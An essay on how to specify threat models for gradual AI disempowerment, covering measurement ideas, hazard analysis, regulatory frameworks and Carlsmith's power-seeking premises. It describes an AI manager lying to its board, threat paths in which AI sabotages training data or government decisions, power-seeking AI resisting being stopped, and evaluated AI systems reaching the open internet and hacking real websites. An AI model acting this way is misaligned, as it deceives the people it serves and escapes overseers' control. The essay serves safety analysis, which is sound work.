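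Most of these measure how much people use AI, not how much power they have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who let AI write all their code. They may have lost control of their work, or they may be getting far more of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues list this difficulty among their open research questions.

Other researchers have proposed an index of the inequalities of power that AI creates. It would combine many indicators into one figure, as Stanford's AI Index does for AI in general. Such an index could show a few companies gaining power over everyone else. It would be less useful for detecting the outcome the critics doubted, in which those companies' owners lose power too, because inequality between people wouldn't change if they all lost influence at the same rate.

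*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks at individuals instead, examining disempowerment in people's real conversations with chatbots. Douglas and Duvenaud, who worked on the original paper, also worked on this one. It connects these conversations to the larger thesis through competition. Suppose that newspaper editors who rely on AI publish faster than those who don't, but their articles express slightly different values than they would have expressed alone. If the faster newspapers drive out the others, the public will increasingly read articles that don't quite express what their editors meant. Evidence that chatbots influence editors would support only part of this argument, which also requires evidence that the influenced newspapers outcompete the others.

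*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* also suggests testing the people who are supposed to supervise AI. A researcher could slip plainly wrong decisions in among those an official has to approve, and count how many the official rejects. If the official approves them all, they are no longer supervising the AI. This is one of the few proposals that measure control directly, and a government could try it now.

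A commenter warned that a test of whether people spot planted mistakes would miss cases in which they notice a mistake but do nothing, because they fear liability or because the institution responds too slowly. Robodebt was partly such a case. Government lawyers questioned income averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, so they would have done well on the test. To catch such cases, the test would have to follow each planted mistake until somebody stopped it.

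## What a threat model must specify to guide safety work

How much detail a story of gradual disempowerment needs depends on what people want to do with it. A government could start planting mistakes in its officials' work as a test without first deciding whether gradual disempowerment is likely, because the test is cheap and would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. Banning companies from using AI managers would cost far more, so anyone who proposed a ban would need a much better idea of what goes wrong.

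A threat model is an account of how a harm would come about, specific enough to show where someone could prevent it. Engineers in computer security and safety have written such accounts for decades.

### How engineers describe a threat

Security specialists usually ask what they are protecting (the asset), who might attack it (the adversary), how the attacker would get in (the route) and what would stop the attack (the countermeasure). In a hospital, the asset might be patient records and the adversary a gang that wants a ransom. The route might be an infected email that a nurse opens, and backups would be a good countermeasure. If the adversary is a nosy employee with a valid password, backups won't help, but a log of who opened which record would.

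A threat model can guide safety work without naming the adversary if it specifies what the adversary can do. For example, companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must say which attackers their security is meant to keep out. These include groups about as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack, and who start with no access to the company. An engineer can test a network against that description. Similarly, readers of Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like* need to know what the first AI system to fail would control and how well it could cooperate with others, but not which system it would be.

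This method suits Part II because an influence-seeking system can be treated as the adversary. It suits Part I less well, because a police system that pursues a bad measure isn't attacking anyone, at least at first. Safety engineers instead use hazard analysis, in which they start from the harm and work back to the circumstances that could cause it.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how aircraft engineers identify hazards and guard against them. They describe the plane's surroundings and what the system must do, then look for combinations of the two that could hurt someone, such as the nose pitching down without a command. They write safety requirements to rule these out, check that the requirements cover every hazard, and finally check that the finished system meets them. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come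 from a failure of the final check. Problems arise earlier, when engineers miss or underestimate a hazard. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers had not dealt with what would happen if a single sensor failed.

American regulators certify whole aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but not software on its own. They assess software only as part of a particular function in a particular plane, because a program that is harmless in one use may be deadly in another. This is a good reason to ask who deploys which system. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model can't assess every customer's use of it, so Bloomfield and Rushby think the people who build products with the model must do much of the hazard analysis. They also warn against studying the algorithm without the people and organizations around it.

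Some accidents happen even though every part works. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because the jolt of its legs unfolding made the sensors signal a touchdown. The software then switched off the engines, as it was programmed to do after a touchdown, while the lander was still about 40 metres up.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents like this. An analyst lists the losses to avoid, draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they receive, and then considers four ways in which each act of control could go wrong. The analyst then looks for reasons why each might happen. Here is how the method might apply to a board of directors whose company has an AI manager:

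| How control goes wrong | Example | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| The board doesn't act when it should | It lets a harmful contract stand | The reports it receives cover only profit |
| The board's action does harm | It tells the system to stop asking for approval | Rivals have already done so |
| The board acts too late or in the wrong order | It replaces the system after dismissing the staff who could have taken over | Nobody has rehearsed a handover |
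| The board stops too soon or continues too long | It ends its monthly reviews after one good year | It takes the good year as proof of safety |

A writer can use STPA to specify a slow failure in which no machine breaks and nobody has to be malicious, as in each of these rows. That can answer the complaint that a story gives people nothing to work on. But STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of the rows is, so it can't by itself make the story more credible.

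### What AI companies and regulators ask for

Under the Code of Practice, companies must write scenarios for every serious risk they identify, at an "appropriate" level of detail. The glossary defines "appropriate" as whatever is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Companies must then model the paths by which the harm could happen and estimate its probability and severity. They may give the estimate in words, such as "moderate".

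They must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That definition fits Part II well. It fits the Production Web less well, because each company there might be able to shut down its own model but might go bankrupt if it did.

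Slow or societal loss of control can still qualify as an additional risk. The Code's examples of what companies should consider include economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. If measurable danger levels are unsuitable for such a risk, a company can use other criteria instead, so the Code doesn't exclude slow risks for being hard to measure. The larger obstacle is that the AI Act, the law behind the Code, covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If thousands of companies handed supervision over to ordinary, cheap software, the developers of the most advanced models might have nothing to report.

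California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, creates a different obstacle because its definition of catastrophic risk requires the deaths or damage to arise from a single incident. A society's gradual dependence on AI does not develop in a single incident. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research group Apollo Research, list SB 53 and the Code among several recent legal frameworks that mention loss of control. They complain that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what the phrase "concretely denotes".

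In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic explains how it chooses which threats to study. It looks for threats that are likely, very damaging and clearly made worse by AI. They should also look plausible given history, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Anthropic gives more weight to prevention when early warning signs would be hard to get, which favours studying gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues offer a specific reason to expect a break with history, which is that institutions have never before been able to do without people.

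Anthropic's main threat model for misaligned AI concerns sabotage. It sets out eight paths, such as an AI system poisoning the training data of later models or undermining decisions inside a major government. Each path identifies the kind of organization that deploys the system and what the system does there, so Anthropic can ask whether its monitoring would catch it. Anthropic tracks AI's effects on jobs in a separate research programme, but it doesn't say that it separates the two because slow risks are too vague. Anthropic also gives priority to its account of new biological weapons, despite calling that account "inherently uncertain".

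OpenAI came closest to excluding risks that are hard to specify. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can identify a plausible path to severe harm and measure the relevant ability in a model. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Permanent loss of control would be impossible to repair, so it wouldn't be excluded just for being gradual. But OpenAI would struggle to measure this risk by testing one model, because the harm depends on how thousands of organizations use many models.

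Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also relies mainly on testing models. It sets critical levels of ability in areas such as cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. None of these levels measures how much a society depends on AI.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers both kinds of worry. It treats loss of control as a malfunction of AI systems, and effects on work and human autonomy as systemic risks. The report didn't have to tell a company when to stop, so it could discuss slow harms without defining a danger level.

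### Carlsmith's six premises

A writer can make an argument precise without describing a particular catastrophe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the argument into six premises, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would let them do (65%).
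2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
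6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He names no company, product or bad decision, but his premises are explicit, so readers can say exactly which ones they dispute. This doesn't make them agree, but it does help them focus their arguments. When other researchers gave their own figures for the premises, their totals ranged from far below 1% to more than 60%.

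The premises also help to compare kinds of work. If alignment researchers halved the probability of the third premise, the overall probability would fall from about 5.1% to 2.6%. Governments would achieve the same by halving the fifth, for instance by becoming better at containing AI systems that had already done great damage. But the premises don't show which of these is cheaper or more feasible, and Carlsmith deliberately didn't address what people could do about the risk.

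Carlsmith also explained why he concentrated on power-seeking. AI systems that don't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but they won't try to keep the power they have when people try to stop them. He therefore found it much harder to see why people would fail to "notice, contain, and correct the problem" before it became existential. He left out the purely accidental version of Part I because he expected people to correct the problem, not because the scenario was hard to describe. His reason would not apply if people could no longer do without the systems, as in the Production Web.

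### A standard that depends on the decision

These examples suggest that people should ask for more detail when a decision is more expensive or harder to reverse. The table applies a similar standard to companies run by AI managers.

| Purpose | What the account must specify | In the case of AI managers |
|---|---|---|
| Justify attention | A mechanism, and a reason why people might not reverse it | Companies that supervise less grow faster, and later can't manage without the software |
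| Choose between research programmes | The step that matters most, and evidence that would separate rival explanations | Whether the software misleads boards or competition pushes boards to supervise less |
| Set a monitoring threshold | What to measure, who measures it, and what they do at which level | The share of large companies that couldn't run for a week without the software |
| Justify a rule | Who must do what, why it would prevent the harm, what it costs and who enforces it | Large companies must be able to replace their AI manager within a fixed time |

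Critch's story of the Production Web gives a university enough reason to study how boards supervise software, or a foundation enough reason to pay for a few case studies, even though nobody knows how strong the competitive pressure in the story would be. A warning that AI will somehow corrupt business would not be enough, because a researcher wouldn't know what to look for.

A foundation with $50 million to spend needs a more detailed threat model, because it has to decide what kind of research to fund. It could compare water companies, most of which have no local rivals, with online shops, which have thousands. If the boards of water companies gave up supervision just as quickly, competition would probably not be the main cause. The department that ran Robodebt also had no rivals, and it stopped checking debts by hand. Researchers could also give some boards a much cheaper way to review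 decisions. If those boards then reviewed more of them, cost would be part of the explanation.

A monitoring threshold requires a number and someone who will act on it. A regulator could run a yearly drill in which large companies switch off their AI managers for a week and have people do the work. Suppose the regulator thinks that it is dangerous for 40% of large companies to fail the drill, that the share failing doubles every year, and that passing and enforcing a law takes three years. It must then act when 5% fail, because three doublings turn 5% into 40%.

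If the share doubles every six months, it doubles six times in three years, so the regulator must act when it is about 0.6%. In a sample of 200 companies that is roughly one failure, which could easily be an accident. When change is this fast, the threshold is useless unless lawmakers prepare the law in advance. A writer who leaves out the speed may still show that the problem deserves attention, but can't tell a regulator when to act.

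Even a precise threshold can stop working. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed its thresholds. A month later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in its assessment of a new model, and that its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. The drill could fail in the same way if companies learned to prepare for the week of the drill but remained helpless the rest of the time.

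A rule needs the most detail, because it forces people to spend money. Since January 2025, European banks and insurers have had to plan how they would leave a supplier of computer services they depend on for important work. Lawmakers could extend this duty to cover AI managers. Suppose the rule required each company to keep 50 trained people in reserve, at $200,000 each per year. That $10 million is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that takes in $20 million. The rule would need a minimum company size, and evidence that companies below it could fail without bringing down the rest of the economy.

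It would also have to bind the companies that use the software. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic suggested rules for developers that train models above a certain size and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These rules could require a developer to test its model for sabotage, but they wouldn't stop a supermarket chain from dismissing all the staff who know how to order its food.

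### Alignment research or competition policy

Suppose the supermarket's board asks its AI manager whether a new contract would leave the company unable to buy from anyone else. The manager knows that it would, but says no because the contract will improve this year's profit. This is a failure of alignment, and researchers could work on training systems to answer honestly or on detecting when they don't. Splitting the supermarket into five smaller chains would help little if all five bought the same software.

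Now suppose the manager answers truthfully, and the board signs the contract anyway because its rivals are getting the lower price. More honest software won't help, because the board already knows the truth. The board needs assurance that its rivals will have to refuse the contract too, which a law that applies to all of them could provide. This is why Critch thinks work on bargaining matters as well as work on alignment.

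Ordinary competition policy could make the second supermarket's problem worse. Competition authorities usually try to keep prices low by preventing companies from dominating a market. If they broke up a large chain that could afford careful supervision, the smaller chains might face more pressure to cut supervision. The authorities might also treat an agreement among rivals to keep their monthly reviews as an illegal cartel. A government that accepted Critch's explanation would have to allow such agreements or require the reviews itself. But breaking up companies could be right if the main danger were a few owners gaining too much power.

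Alignment research could help in both cases by reducing the time supervision takes. If a board could get an honest summary of a month's decisions in an hour, it would lose little by reading it. But a board that trusts its software is more likely to dismiss the people who could do the software's work. A foundation that funded only alignment research might therefore leave companies with better software but less able to operate without it.

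### The bias towards risks that are easy to describe

Asking for detail skews safety work toward risks that are easy to describe. People can describe an attack on a power station more easily than a slow change in who makes decisions, so an organization that funds only well-specified risks will spend its money studying such attacks. It will then have more experts on them, who will write better scenarios, and the slow change will look even vaguer by comparison. METR, an organization that tests AI models, has published a template with example scenarios and danger levels for the four risks that the Code of Practice always covers. A company that wants to study some other risk has to write its own.

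This is the failure that Part I describes. How well someone can specify a risk is a proxy for how much attention it deserves, and a safety team judged by that proxy will optimize for it. The team could produce excellent threat models every year while the danger grew in areas those models didn't cover.

Concrete lists of threats can also give false reassurance. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's August report, which again relied on eight paths to disaster. He found concrete threat models helpful, but worried that people would use them and ignore others. He rejected the claim that ruling out these eight would rule out everything else. If developers plan their defences around a list, success against it is weak evidence that they are safe from dangers they didn't list.

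Mowshowitz gave some evidence that this matters in practice. During one of Anthropic's evaluations, AI systems had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. By his account, the August threat model also concentrated on deliberate harm and left out honest mistakes. In February, Anthropic had included such mistakes in high-stakes situations. If he is right, Anthropic's August account of the danger was more formal but covered less.

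Bloomfield and Rushby had a similar complaint about the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which they thought focused narrowly on malicious users of very advanced systems. They worried that systems that are only fairly good could put people out of work, do their jobs worse than they did, and fill the world with mediocre information until people stop trusting institutions. None of this requires a malicious user, and there may never be a single event that someone can report as an incident.

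The worry is strongest when the details emerge too late to be useful. For example, a regulator who waited for proof that companies couldn't run without their AI managers would get it only after the companies had come to depend on them.

But dropping the demand for detail would create the opposite problem. As Ben Garfinkel pointed out, a worry can last just because nobody can analyse it properly. If a vague story were enough to justify a law, anyone could justify a law by making up a story. A well-described risk can also deserve funding over a larger but vaguer one, because people know how to reduce it.

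Suppose a foundation can afford one of two projects. The first would halve a well-understood 2% risk of disaster, reducing it by one percentage point. The second would research a vaguer 6% risk that nobody knows how to reduce. If the research has a 40% chance of finding a way to halve that risk, the expected reduction is 1.2 points (40% of 3), before counting the cost of putting the discovery to use. If the chance is only 10%, the expected reduction is 0.3 points, and the foundation should choose the first project.

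So to justify spending on a vague risk, the foundation needs some reason to think that research will make it less vague, however large the risk is. It could set aside part of its budget for risks that meet only the lowest standard, and ask each applicant which missing detail they expect to find. Someone studying AI managers might promise to measure how long ten companies take to get back to normal after switching off their AI managers. The result wouldn't justify a law, but the next person who proposed one could use it as a first estimate.
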